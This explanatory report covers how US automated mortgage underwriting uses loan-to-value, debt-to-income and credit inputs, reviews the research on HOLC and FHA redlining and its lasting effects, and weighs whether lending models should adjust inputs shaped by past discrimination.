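# Redlining, Mortgage Models and the Case for Adjusting Inputs Shaped by Past Discrimination

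## How mortgage models decide and what redlining was

A mortgage is a loan for buying a home that lets the lender take and sell the home if the borrower stops paying. US lenders now use software for much of the work of judging applications, a practice called automated underwriting. The software uses data about the borrower, the loan and the property to estimate how likely the borrower is to fall behind. Redlining is the older practice of refusing or restricting mortgage credit in a neighbourhood because of who lives there. Congress outlawed it in 1968, but its effects can persist. A family refused a mortgage in 1950 had no home equity to pass on, which may partly explain a grandchild's small down payment in 2026. Researchers, lawyers and lenders disagree about whether a lending model should use such a figure unchanged or correct it first.

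### One application, from inputs to price

Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, which gives them money to make new loans. Its software, Desktop Underwriter, is the leading automated underwriting system in the US mortgage market, according to *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024), a paper written for the company. A lender enters an application, and the software returns a recommendation that affects whether Fannie Mae will buy the loan.

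A hypothetical buyer's household earns $7,500 a month, a little above the area median. The house costs $300,000 and the buyer has $36,000 to put down, so the loan is $264,000. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the home's value, here 88%. A buyer with a large stake in the home is less likely to fall behind, and if the lender has to sell the home, the sale is more likely to cover the debt.

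Fannie Mae's *Loan-to-Value (LTV) Ratios* (2022) requires lenders to use the sale price or the appraised value, whichever is lower, as the "value" in that ratio. If an appraiser puts this house at $285,000, the ratio rises to 93% after rounding, even though the buyer, the price and the loan haven't changed. The buyer would need another $13,200 in cash to bring it back to 88%.

The next factor is the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. If the new housing payment, including taxes and insurance, is $2,200 and the buyer also pays $800 a month on a car and student loans, the total is $3,000 out of $7,500 in monthly income, or 40%. Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) sets the ceiling at 50% for loans that go through the software. For loans that a person underwrites, the ceiling is 36%, or up to 45% for borrowers with high enough credit scores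 and enough savings.

The remaining inputs are mostly savings and credit record. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists them along with the direction in which each one pushes the estimate:

- Savings left over after the purchase count in the buyer's favour. The measure is how many monthly payments they would cover; $6,600 would cover three.
- A long credit history helps. Late payments hurt, recent ones more than old ones, and so does heavy use of the available credit on cards. A bankruptcy or foreclosure marks the borrower as high risk.
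- The software ignores medical debts in collection. It can count a year of rent payments, but only as a plus.
- A single-unit house carries less risk than a building with two to four units, and a manufactured home carries the most.

No single factor decides the result. A low loan-to-value ratio or large savings can make up for a weakness elsewhere, and Schwartz and Threadgill write that problems arise when several high-risk factors combine without enough strengths to offset them. The best result is "Approve/Eligible", and the others are "Approve/Ineligible" and "Refer with Caution". If errors in a credit report caused a "Refer with Caution" result, Fannie Mae lets the lender consider underwriting the loan manually.

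A mortgage model needs a cutoff on its scale of predicted risk. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae also required a minimum credit score of 620. A credit score is an outside company's summary of a borrower's credit report, and FICO's is the best known. *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* announced that Fannie Mae would replace this minimum with a threshold on its own risk estimate. Fannie Mae expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals, and explained that its Desktop Underwriter software does not use outside credit scores to assess risk.

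The credit score still affects the price of the loan, though. Fannie Mae charges lenders an upfront fee on each loan, which lenders generally pass on to borrowers in the interest rate or the closing costs. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) sets the fee by credit score and loan-to-value ratio. At a loan-to-value ratio of 88%, a buyer with a FICO score of 690 faces a fee of 1.5% of the loan, or $3,960. With a score of 770, the fee would be 0.5%, or $1,320.

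Fees in the grid are highest for loans between 80% and 85% of the home's value and then fall, so the low appraisal that pushed our buyer to 93% would lower the fee to 1.375%. This is probably because borrowers above 80% normally also pay for private mortgage insurance, which covers part of any loss. The grid does not include the debt-to-income ratio. Fannie Mae announced a fee based on it in January 2023 but dropped it that May. Fannie Mae also waives the grid's fees for first-time buyers with incomes at or below the area median (the limit is a little higher in expensive areas), so past discrimination does not always lead to higher fees.

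### Approvals and defaults as labels

Whoever builds such a model has to choose the outcome it will predict, which statisticians call the label. In lending, the two obvious candidates are past approvals and past defaults.

A lender can train a model on old applications and the decisions loan officers made on them. The model then predicts what the officers would have decided, and neither it nor the data measures whether the people they turned away would have repaid. If the officers turned away applicants from certain streets, a model that fits their decisions well will tend to turn away similar applicants. Removing race from the data may not prevent this, because location can serve as a proxy, which is a permitted variable that carries information about a prohibited one.

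A model trained on defaults, such as Fannie Mae's, predicts missed payments. *Historical Credit Score Files* describes the Fannie Score, a borrower-level score, typically between 400 and 950, that forms part of the risk assessment in Fannie Mae's software. The company estimates the score from a sample of its own past loans to predict delinquency on mortgages, whereas outside credit scores predict delinquency on any kind of account.

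Training a model on loan outcomes can show that a lender's hunches are wrong. Schwartz and Threadgill report that, among otherwise similar loans, borrowers with a meaningful share of student debt performed better than borrowers with none, and first-time buyers performed as well as or better than previous owners. Fannie Mae changed the model accordingly, and both traits now help an applicant.

Past discrimination can still affect a model that uses defaults as its label, however. First, lenders can't observe defaults on loans they never made. If they once approved only the very strongest applicants from a neighbourhood, those borrowers' repayment records are a poor guide to how other people there would have repaid. The second problem is harder to fix with better data, because the missed payments are real. A borrower whose family has no savings to fall back on is more likely to miss payments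 after losing a job, and discrimination may be part of the reason the family has no savings. Using defaults instead of approvals removes the loan officer's prejudice from the label, but not the effects of discrimination on the borrower's finances.

Outsiders study these outcomes mostly through HMDA data, the public record of mortgage applications that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The data include the lender's decision and, unusually for financial records, the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, cite estimates that the data capture between 80 and 92 percent of US mortgages. The data include credit scores and loan-to-value ratios only from 2018, and the credit scores are in a confidential version open to users within the Federal Reserve System. HMDA data also don't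 show which borrowers later fell behind on payments.

To measure defaults, Elzayn and colleagues matched approved applications to the payment records of large mortgage servicers, the firms that collect monthly payments. They counted a loan as in default if it was ever 90 or more days late within its first two years. After filtering, they had about 39 million loans from 2004 to 2021. Black Americans were substantially more likely than white Americans both to have an application rejected and to default on an approved loan, which makes it harder to settle what is fair through the choice of label.

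### Redlining and the laws against it

Lenders were redlining before the federal government got involved, according to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, but two federal agencies formalised the practice in the 1930s. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) refinanced the mortgages of homeowners in trouble during the Depression. It also drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk, from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous"). Assessors expected homes to hold their value in B areas, marked in blue, and to lose value in C areas, marked in yellow. They rated D areas, marked in red, as having minimal value and a dangerous risk of default (FRED Blog, 2021). Predominantly Black neighbourhoods usually got the red grade, according to the Chicago Fed.

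The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured mortgages by covering the lender's loss if a borrower defaulted. Lending was therefore riskier, and credit harder to get, in neighbourhoods where the agency would not insure. Its appraisers worked from the FHA's *Underwriting Manual* (1938), which treated the race of the neighbours as an input to a risk rating. The extract in Bill of Rights Institute's *Federal Housing Administration (FHA) Underwriting Manual, 1938* tells them to check a property's surroundings for "incompatible racial and social groups" and says that, for a neighbourhood to stay stable, "properties shall continue to be occupied by the same social and racial classes".

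Historians dispute how much of the damage each agency caused. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2022) attributes it mainly to the FHA and finds that HOLC lent broadly in Black neighbourhoods.

Congress responded with four laws in a decade, which Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, treat as the foundation of fair lending regulation:

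| Year | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Fair Housing Act | Forbids discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes |
| 1974 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Forbids discrimination in any credit transaction; Congress added race to its list of protected traits in 1976 |
| 1975 | Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Makes lenders report and publish data on mortgages |
| 1977 | Community Reinvestment Act | Obliges lenders to serve low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods |

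Only the first two forbid discrimination outright. Courts have read both to cover two kinds of discrimination, but in 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed the second kind from its rules under the credit act.

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of race or another protected trait. A lender that required higher credit scores from Black applicants than from white ones would be doing this. A lender that corrected only Black applicants' figures would at least have to defend itself against the same charge.

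Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others, without sufficient justification. Refusing all loans under $100,000 might have a disparate impact where homes in Black neighbourhoods sell for less, even if the lender never considered race.

### What it means to normalise an input

None of these laws changed the savings or home values that families already had. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia et al., 2022) compared Black and white applicants in the 2020 HMDA data and found that the two groups had different distributions of loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios. It attributes the difference to historical discrimination, which limited the wealth that Black families could build through housing. It proposes starting by working out what those distributions would look like without that history.

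Normalising an input means changing it, or how a model uses it, to remove the estimated effect of past discrimination. For example, researchers might estimate that the buyer with $36,000 to put down would have had $60,000 if the FHA had been willing to insure a mortgage for the buyer's grandparents. A lender that normalised the down payment would run the model with a loan-to-value ratio of 80% instead of 88%, and the predicted risk would fall.

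According to So and colleagues, a model should not take a figure as it stands if discrimination helped to produce it. They think even a perfectly accurate lending algorithm will reproduce and amplify racial disparities if it takes unequal starting points as given. On that view, using the 88% penalizes the buyer again for what happened to the grandparents.

But the loan is still $264,000. If house prices fell by 15% soon after the purchase, the home would be worth $255,000, and a buyer who lost a job could not repay the lender in full by selling it. A buyer who had actually put down $60,000 would owe $240,000 and could repay it. The risk is the same whatever the reason for the small down payment, and an adjusted ratio would hide that risk from the lender without giving the buyer any more money.

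If the appraiser valued a $300,000 house at $285,000 because of who lives nearby, using the higher value makes the ratio more accurate, and the lender gives up nothing. The $36,000 down payment, however, was correct to begin with, and the case for changing it depends on an estimate of what one family would have had if the FHA had acted differently some eighty years ago.

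## Who redlined and what it did to neighbourhoods

The claim that a family would have put down $60,000 instead of $36,000 if the FHA had acted differently depends on how much harm redlining did and who did it. Economists have mostly measured the harm with HOLC's maps, largely because those maps survive. The FHA apparently destroyed its neighbourhood ratings after a lawsuit in 1969, and its map of Chicago is the only one that researchers can compare with a HOLC map. The best estimates therefore measure the effects of HOLC's grades, even though most of the evidence about refused credit concerns the FHA.

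### Comparing two sides of a line

A simple comparison of D areas with C areas overstates the damage the maps did, because HOLC gave its lowest grade to places that were already poor, and many of them would have stayed poor without a map. The racial gap also existed before the maps. In 1930, Black residents made up 14.6% of the population in the areas HOLC later graded D, compared with 1.5% in those it later graded C.

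Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, tried to get around this with maps of 149 cities and census records from 1910 to 2010. They looked only at people living within a quarter of a mile of a boundary between two grades, since neighbours that close share the same jobs, shops and buses. That made the two sides more alike, but they still differed before the maps were drawn. Across the average D–C boundary, the gap in the Black share of residents grew from 3 percentage points in 1910 to 7 in 1930.

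So they looked for lines that HOLC could have drawn but didn't. They laid a half-mile grid over each city and kept the grid lines that ran inside a single grade. Most of these lines had nearly identical blocks on either side, but at a few, the two sides differed as much in 1930 as they did at a real boundary. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability p that HOLC would have put a boundary on each line, given the differences across it in race, immigration, home ownership, house values and rents before the maps. They weighted each comparison line by p/(1−p), so a line with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 4 and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.25. After this weighting, the gaps at the comparison lines before the maps were almost the same as those at HOLC's boundaries, and had grown at almost the same rate.

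The estimated effect of the maps in a given year is then:

(change since 1930 in the gap at HOLC's boundaries) − (change since 1930 in the gap at the comparison lines)

For the Black share of residents at D–C boundaries in 1970, this comes to 11.1 points. Only about half of that comes from the gap widening at the real boundaries. The rest comes from the comparison lines, where a gap of 5.3 points in 1930 had almost closed by 1960. The method assumes that the gaps at HOLC's boundaries would also have closed without the maps.

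Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) point out in *The HOLC Maps* how that assumption could fail. The local estate agents who advised HOLC may have known which streets separated neighbourhoods with different futures, and ignored streets that only looked similar in the census. In that case, the gaps at the comparison lines were temporary and those at HOLC's boundaries were not, so the method attributes to the maps a difference that would have emerged without them.

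Aaronson and colleagues use two further designs that answer part of this objection. One keeps only the HOLC boundaries to which their model gave a below-median probability of being drawn. To close a shape, a mapmaker may have used a convenient street even though the areas on either side were similar. These boundaries had essentially no racial gap in 1910, 1920 or 1930, so the design doesn't need comparison lines. A gap opened after the maps were drawn and reached 9.1 points by 1970. Temporary gaps closing elsewhere can't explain that result, but mapmakers' knowledge of things the census doesn't record still could.

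The other design compares whole cities, so it does not rely on boundaries between neighbourhoods. HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities that had between 40,000 and 50,000 residents in 1930 with 26 unmapped cities that had between 30,000 and 40,000. In 1930 the home ownership rate was 48% in the mapped cities and 46% in the unmapped ones. By 1980 it was 55% and 58%, a relative loss of 5 points for the mapped cities. Their house values and rents also grew more slowly. Estate agents' knowledge of particular streets did not determine whether a city had 40,000 people. The researchers repeated the comparison at 25,000 people, where HOLC's policy did not change, as a check. Three of the four outcomes showed no such pattern, and home ownership moved in the opposite direction.

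This is the cleanest of the three designs, but it has the least data. It uses only 53 small cities, and HOLC gave a C or D to almost 90% of the census tracts in the smaller cities it mapped, so the result may not apply to Chicago or Philadelphia. It also can't separate the effect of a bad grade from the effect of living in a mapped city. To separate them, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2022), in *The Effects of Federal “Redlining” Maps*, trained an algorithm on census records to draw maps like HOLC's and had it grade neighbourhoods in cities below the cutoff. They could then compare areas that received a D with areas that would have received one. A later paper, *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* (2024), uses the same cutoff.

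### How the gaps changed over the decades

The gaps that Aaronson and colleagues found at HOLC's boundaries mostly widened until about 1970 or 1980 and then narrowed:

| | D side compared with C side | C side compared with B side |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of residents | 11.3 points higher in 1970, 3.4 in 2010 | Over 8 points higher in 1970, about 2 in 2010 |
| Home ownership | 3 to 4 points lower until 1980, 1 to 2 from 1990 to 2010 | About 5.5 points lower in 1950, 7 to 8 from 1990 to 2010 |
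| House values | 16% lower in 1930, 27% in 1980, 2.6% in 2010 | 7.5% lower in 2010 |

The rent gap at D–C boundaries followed a similar course but began to narrow earlier. It shrank steadily after 1950, though it had not quite closed by 2010.

There is some reason to doubt the home ownership estimate for D–C boundaries. The gap there was already about 4 percentage points in 1930 and hardly changed for fifty years, so the estimated effect comes almost entirely from gaps closing at the comparison lines. It also has the weakest statistical evidence of the D–C results. After correcting for the four outcomes tested, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance is about 8%, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for house values. Estimates based on the boundaries that HOLC drew more or less arbitrarily are similar for most outcomes. The exception is home ownership at C–B boundaries, where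 the 2010 estimate falls from 7 points to 3.5.

The C–B results are also odd. Hardly any Black people lived in either B or C areas when HOLC drew the maps, yet the lasting losses in home ownership and house values are larger along C–B borders than at the edges of the red (D) areas. Aaronson and colleagues call this "yellow-lining" and suggest several explanations without settling on one. One is that lenders may already have been avoiding D areas, so a bad grade made more difference to a C area. Another is that the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 may have steered loans towards the poorest areas, which were more often D than C.

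They also estimated how much of the gaps between whole neighbourhoods, not just between the strips along a boundary, the maps could account for. Between 1950 and 1980, the maps could account for 15 to 30% of the gaps between D and C areas in home ownership and in the Black share of residents, and 40% of the gap in house values. Between C and B areas, the maps could account for about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values. After 1980, the share drops to between 0 and 20% for every outcome. The timing fits the civil rights laws of 1968 to 1977, but those laws applied to the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected cities for comparison.

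They attribute the losses to fewer buyers being able to borrow. House prices then fall, and once a house is worth less than it would cost to rebuild, its owner has little reason to repair it. They cite Jacob Krimmel's finding that between 1940 and 1970 the number of housing units on the D side fell by 20% relative to the C side. Some families who couldn't get a mortgage bought "on contract", paying the seller in instalments. These families owned no part of the house until the final payment, and could lose everything they had paid if they missed an instalment.

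So and colleagues compared larger areas over a longer period. They matched each D-graded neighbourhood with up to 100 better-graded neighbourhoods within 15 km, weighted so that the two groups were similar in 1940. They estimated the return on buying a home and holding it for ten years. In the 1940s the return was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in D areas. The difference disappeared after the Fair Housing Act and for a time reversed, but by 2016, after the foreclosure crisis, it was back to roughly its size before the Act. Home values in D areas were lower throughout. Home ownership among non-white people rose sharply after 1968, by about 10 percentage points more in D areas than in the matched ones. Non-white families were now getting mortgages and using them to buy in segregated neighbourhoods where homes were worth less.

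So and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are causal only if they measured everything that affected both a neighbourhood's grade and its later fortunes, and that the historical data are too limited for that. Their census series also begins in 1940, so they can't check whether the D areas were already falling behind in the 1920s. That check made Aaronson and colleagues distrust a simple comparison. Its absence may be one reason So and colleagues find a large gap in 2016, when the gap in house values at D–C boundaries had nearly disappeared by 2010. The other reason is that a D area can differ from an A area 10 km away in many ways unrelated to the map.

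All of these estimates are about places, but the family of the buyer with $36,000 may have moved several times since the 1930s. *The Long-run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children* (Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) followed people instead, linking children aged 16 and under in the 1940 census to tax returns from 1974 and 1979 and to the 2000 census. Children from the lower-graded side of a boundary completed about 0.2 fewer years of school. As adults, they earned 2.9% less in wages and had 4.3% lower total income. Around 96% had left their childhood census tract by the 1970s, so the losses persisted after people moved away.

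Less schooling can't fully explain the children's income losses. If it did, each lost year of school would have reduced wages by about 14%, but other research on the period estimates around 8%. The researchers suggest that parents lost housing wealth or had to move more often. Income losses were larger for homeowners' children, which is consistent with lost housing wealth, but the difference is not statistically significant.

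The great majority of the children in this study were white, because most children in these neighbourhoods were. The estimated loss of schooling was much larger for non-white children, but too imprecise to rely on. The best evidence that a neighbourhood's bad grade lowered children's adult income therefore comes mostly from white families.

### Which agency refused the credit

HOLC made about 90% of its loans before it began its mapping project in 1935, and it did not act on the grades on its maps. For *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose, Snowden and Storrs traced individual loans. The FHA's own records of where it insured mortgages are gone, but counties keep permanent records of every mortgage on a property. Searching those records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, they found more than 16,000 loans that HOLC had made or the FHA had insured.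 They placed each one on the HOLC map and looked up the borrowers in the census.

| | Homeowners living in D areas | HOLC loans in D areas | FHA-insured loans in D areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Peoria | 29.8% | 19.4% | 2.2% |
| Greensboro | 18.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% |

The borrowers HOLC and the FHA served differed in the same way. In Baltimore, Black families were 4% of homeowners and about 10% of HOLC's borrowers. In Greensboro they were 22.9% of homeowners and 21.5% of HOLC's borrowers. The FHA insured one mortgage for a Black borrower in Greensboro, a city with about 1,300 Black homeowners, and none in Peoria. In Baltimore it insured 25, reaching about 2% of the city's Black homeowners, while it reached 8% of white homeowners.

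HOLC existed to rescue existing mortgages, so it lent wherever homeowners were in trouble and left segregation as it was. Some Black applicants complained of discrimination, and the loan records don't show whom it turned away. A HOLC loan also didn't guarantee that a family kept its house. A Black schoolteacher in Greensboro named Hazel refinanced with a $2,300 HOLC loan in 1935, on a street that HOLC later coloured red, and lost the house to foreclosure in 1940.

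The FHA's job was different because Congress wanted it to revive the building industry and told it to insure only "economically sound" mortgages. Its typical borrower had a house worth more than about three-quarters of the city's owner-occupied homes, and most borrowers had moved in the previous five years. Some of the pattern in the table therefore comes from a preference for new and expensive houses. But builders put up almost no new houses for Black buyers, and the FHA considered a neighbourhood a bad risk if its racial make-up might change.

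Morgan Park in Baltimore shows how these rules worked together. Morgan College developed it for Black residents, many of them professors, and the deeds excluded white people. It was suburban, fairly new and cut off from the white areas around it. Of its 26 Black homeowners, 11 had FHA-insured loans. The FHA would insure Black borrowers, then, as long as they were well off and lived in a separate Black suburb, but hardly any such suburbs existed.

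The strongest argument against HOLC's maps as the cause is timing. The FHA began insuring mortgages in the three cities in spring 1935, and HOLC finished its maps of them between May 1937 and October 1938. In both 1935 and 1936, the FHA was already insuring very few loans in the areas that HOLC would later colour red. The FHA had its own housing data. New Deal relief agencies had surveyed housing block by block in 152 cities by the end of 1935, and in January of that year the FHA published a study of Peoria, about 200 pages long, with data for all 1,167 of the city's blocks.

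In their paper on children, Aaronson and colleagues reply that the little insurance the FHA provided in D areas shrank to almost nothing after 1937, when the FHA could have received HOLC's maps. That is true, but the amount was already very small. C areas are a better test, since the estimated losses are largest at C–B boundaries. The FHA's share of loans there was around 25% both before and after the maps. If the maps did hurt C areas in the first few years, it was probably not through the FHA.

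The maps could have affected neighbourhoods through private lenders, but the evidence that lenders saw them is thin. HOLC's policy was to keep the maps inside the government. A Chicago real estate official once wrote to the head of the mapping project hoping to "borrow" a map "when you are not looking". The historian Amy Hillier takes the letter as a sign that HOLC guarded its maps, while Aaronson and colleagues count it among the signs that some lenders got hold of them. HOLC also relied on local professionals to make the maps. Of the 14 people who reviewed the Cleveland map, eight worked for lenders or appraisers, and they probably didn't need a copy to act on the opinions they had given HOLC.

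Lenders did follow the FHA. In January 1937, four months before HOLC finished its map of Baltimore, a lender there wrote that an FHA-insured mortgage on a block gave his firm "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". But savings and loan associations, local lenders that saw the FHA as a competitor, kept lending in areas it avoided and asked for larger down payments or faster repayment where they saw more risk. Redlining therefore often left families in those areas with a worse loan rather than no loan.

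### What a grade measures

HOLC's maps may have changed little about who could borrow, but they still show how HOLC graded neighbourhoods. Its staff worked with local estate agents, lenders and officials, and judged each area on its housing, amenities, residents' incomes, and racial and ethnic make-up. Fishback and colleagues compared the maps with census data for nine large northern cities to find out what the grades reflected. More than 97% of Black residents lived in areas that HOLC later graded red, but so did 49% of white residents. Because these cities had far more white residents, white people made up 82% of the red areas' population and 92% of their homeowners.

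The boundaries also followed real differences. In 1930, house prices were 9% lower on the D side of a future boundary than on the C side, residents had lower-paid occupations, and the Black share of residents was about 5 percentage points higher. The mapmakers' forecasts were good as well. During the 1930s, house prices grew 46% more in areas where they expected improvement than in areas where they expected decline. This accuracy raises the concern that they could have foreseen the later gaps too.

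Fishback and colleagues then tested how far race itself had decided the grades by predicting each area's grade from characteristics other than the Black share of its population, such as rents, house prices and occupations. Black areas graded D looked worse off on these characteristics than white areas graded D, the opposite of what we would expect if HOLC had marked down Black areas for being Black. To see how much difference biased line-drawing could have made, they also reassigned Black households clustered just inside the D boundaries to the C side. They concluded that racial bias in drawing the maps explains 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas.

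The 4 to 20% figure measures how much bias the mapmakers added to neighbourhoods that were already segregated and poor. It doesn't show that race mattered little, because it takes house prices, rents and occupations as given, and discrimination had been shaping all three for decades, as Fishback and colleagues stress. The mapmakers were also open about their views. In the notes for one red area in Tacoma, they wrote that it might have been a "low yellow" area without its Black and "low class Foreign" families.

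The findings about HOLC and the FHA can be reconciled if the two agencies drew their lines along similar streets. The FHA could then have done most of the damage, while HOLC's boundaries still marked where it happened. In Chicago the lines often did match, and about 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both maps. The paper on children accepts this explanation and uses its results as a proxy for the effects of federal redlining in general. It adds that its estimates are probably too low, because wherever the two maps disagree, the HOLC boundary is in the wrong place and the measured effect is smaller. Wenfei Xu's study of Chicago, which the paper cites, is consistent with this argument because it found larger effects on home values from the FHA's grades than from HOLC's.

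The estimates are too low if misplaced boundaries are the main source of error, but too high if the main source is that the mapmakers foresaw which areas would decline. No one has measured both errors well enough to say which is larger.

The population cutoff is harder to reconcile, because the FHA's rules didn't change at 40,000 people and its own redlining should not have produced a difference there. Perhaps the maps did influence someone who controlled credit. Or the FHA may have had better data on the mapped cities. In 1942 the Census Bureau published block-by-block housing figures for cities of more than 50,000 people, and the mapped cities were more likely to have reached that size because they were larger to begin with. The FHA could then have screened their neighbourhoods more finely. This is a conjecture, but with only 53 cities in the comparison, a few could be enough to produce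 a difference.

The boundary estimates also leave out what may have been the FHA's largest effect. By the 1950s the FHA and the Veterans Administration, which backed mortgages for former soldiers, together insured about half of all outstanding home mortgages, many of them in suburbs that did not exist when HOLC drew its maps. A Black family that could not buy in one of those suburbs missed the gains that white buyers there made. The estimates can't capture that loss because they compare two sides of a street in the old city, yet it matters most for the grandparents of the buyer with $36,000.

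Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled these questions. In *Historical Redlining and Disparities in Neighborhood Violence*, Mello and Cho (2026) found that gun violence changes sharply at the old boundaries. They estimate that redlining accounts for 5% of today's differences between groups in exposure to gun violence. Like the others, this estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened at those boundaries without the maps. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2025 paper in the *American Journal of Public Health* that reverses the usual account, arguing that the pursuit of profit in the property market shaped HOLC's maps.

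A D grade is therefore best read as a record of what local property professionals thought of an area in the late 1930s, and as a rough guide to where the FHA would not insure mortgages. It is a poor guide to which families lost out, which matters if it is used to justify an adjustment. Most homeowners in the red areas were white. According to the Climate and Community Institute's *Lessons from the study of redlining and health for green housing investment*, most of the segregated, majority-Black neighbourhoods with the lowest life expectancy today never received a D.

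## How past exclusion reaches the figures lenders use today

Mortgage applications don't include HOLC grades. Any effect of redlining on a family reaches the lender through savings, a house price, debts and a credit file, all of which many other things have shaped too. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis distinguishes two kinds of biased input. A biased-world input is accurate but reflects earlier discrimination, as the buyer's $36,000 in savings may. A biased-measurement input misstates what it is meant to measure, such as an appraisal of $285,000 for a house worth $300,000. Lenders have more control over how they measure things than over the world, though Gillis thinks lawyers overestimate how much.

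### Family wealth and the down payment

*Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combines censuses, Southern tax records and household surveys into the first continuous record of the wealth gap between Black and white Americans. In 1860, about 4 million of the country's 4.4 million Black people lived in slavery and could not legally own anything, and white Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person. The ratio fell to 10 by 1920 and 7 by the 1950s, and is about 6 today. In 2019, Black Americans had 17 percent as much wealth per person as white Americans and half as much income.

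Most of that gap is older than redlining. Derenoncourt and her co-authors modelled what would have happened if Black and white Americans had saved at the same rate and made the same capital gains since Emancipation. The wealth ratio would still be 3 to 1, mainly because of the starting gap. Black Americans would have about 33 cents for every dollar white Americans have, instead of 17. So of the 83 cents now missing, about 67 would be missing anyway. The other 16 reflect everything that has held back Black saving and investment since the Civil War, including seized land, Jim Crow laws, redlining and other exclusion from credit. This split is rough because it depends on which cause we remove first, and because the model equalises saving rates and capital gains but not wages.

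The timing of changes in the wealth gap is not clear evidence that redlining in particular caused it either. Progress in closing the gap stalled after 1950, when the FHA was backing white suburbs, but resumed between the 1960s and the 1980s. The gap has widened since then largely because of the stock market. Homes make up almost two-thirds of Black households' assets and stocks only a tiny fraction, and stock prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950. The published version of this research ranks the starting gap as the biggest determinant of today's gap, whereas So and colleagues cite a 2021 draft and name housing.

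Averages like these are a poor guide to down payments, because the wealthiest white households own so many of the shares. Medians are closer to the families who apply for mortgages, but the gap between them is no smaller. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate for 2019, cited by So and colleagues, is $184,000 for white people and $23,000 for Black people, a ratio of 8.

The difference in wealth shows up in mortgage applications. In the 2020 HMDA data, So and colleagues found that Black applicants for conventional loans, which have no federal insurance or guarantee, had higher loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios than white applicants. The figures for conventional loans alone probably understate the difference, because many people with small down payments apply instead for FHA-insured loans, which require only 3.5% down. The average loan-to-value ratio in their sample was 82% for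 conventional loans and 97% for FHA loans. Their counts imply that about 48% of the Black applicants applied for FHA loans, compared with 16% of the white applicants.

Researchers have measured the wealth gap and the difference in loan-to-value ratios. The link from a redlined grandparent to a grandchild's savings is an inference, because none of these studies tracked wealth from one generation to the next. The closest evidence is that children from the lower-graded side of a HOLC boundary had 4.3% lower income as adults. A drop in a down payment from $60,000 to $36,000 is a 40% loss, which is easier to explain if the family never bought a house or missed the suburban gains that the boundary comparisons leave out. The down payment is a biased-world input, but the share of it attributable to redlining could range from very small to large, depending on the family.

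### Neighbourhood prices and appraisals

An appraiser values a house mostly from recent sales of similar homes nearby, so low prices in a neighbourhood lead to low valuations. This isn't a problem in itself for a buyer, because a cheaper house needs a smaller loan and the same down payment covers more of the price. A $30,000 down payment is 10% of a $300,000 house but 15% of a $200,000 one.

The loss falls on people who already own homes. Suppose two families each owe $150,000 on houses they bought for the same price. One house is now worth $260,000 and the other, in a neighbourhood where prices grew more slowly, is worth $220,000. The first family has $110,000 of equity and the second has $70,000. If they refinance, their loan-to-value ratios will be about 58% and 68%. If they sell, the second family will have $40,000 less to put towards its next down payment or its children's. The size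 of the loss depends heavily on when a family sold, because the gap in house values between the D and C sides of HOLC's boundaries had almost closed by 2010.

Besides redlining, white buyers' refusal to live near Black neighbours can push home prices down, even where credit is easy to get. Akbar and others, cited by Derenoncourt and colleagues, studied ten Northern cities during the first Great Migration, when large numbers of Black Southerners moved north. They found that as blocks changed from white to Black, shifts in rents and prices eroded the value of the homes Black families had bought.

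All of that concerns real prices, and so belongs to the biased world. Appraisers can also get the price wrong. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Eriksen and others of 8,531 homes that two appraisers had each valued, on average 82 days apart. In a quarter of cases, the two disagreed about the floor area by more than 100 square feet. They gave the same rating for the home's condition only 32% of the time, and for its quality 26% of the time. Teikari and colleagues estimate that a disagreement about floor area can change a valuation by $20,000 to $50,000, which is more than the $15,000 shortfall that raised our buyer's loan-to-value ratio by five points.

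Errors like these can hurt buyers even if appraisals are too high as often as they are too low. Lenders use the lower of the sale price and the appraisal, so high appraisals don't offset low ones. If a $300,000 house is equally likely to be appraised 5% too high or 5% too low, the lender will use $300,000 half the time and $285,000 the other half, an average of $292,500. If the errors are 10%, the average falls to $285,000. Buyers are therefore at a disadvantage in neighbourhoods where houses are harder to value, even if appraisers aren't prejudiced against the people who live there.

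*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Equity in Mortgage Finance* (Neal, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier Urban Institute work suggesting that automated valuation models make larger errors, relative to the price of the home, in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Part of the reason may be that the same error in dollars is a larger percentage of the price of a cheaper home.

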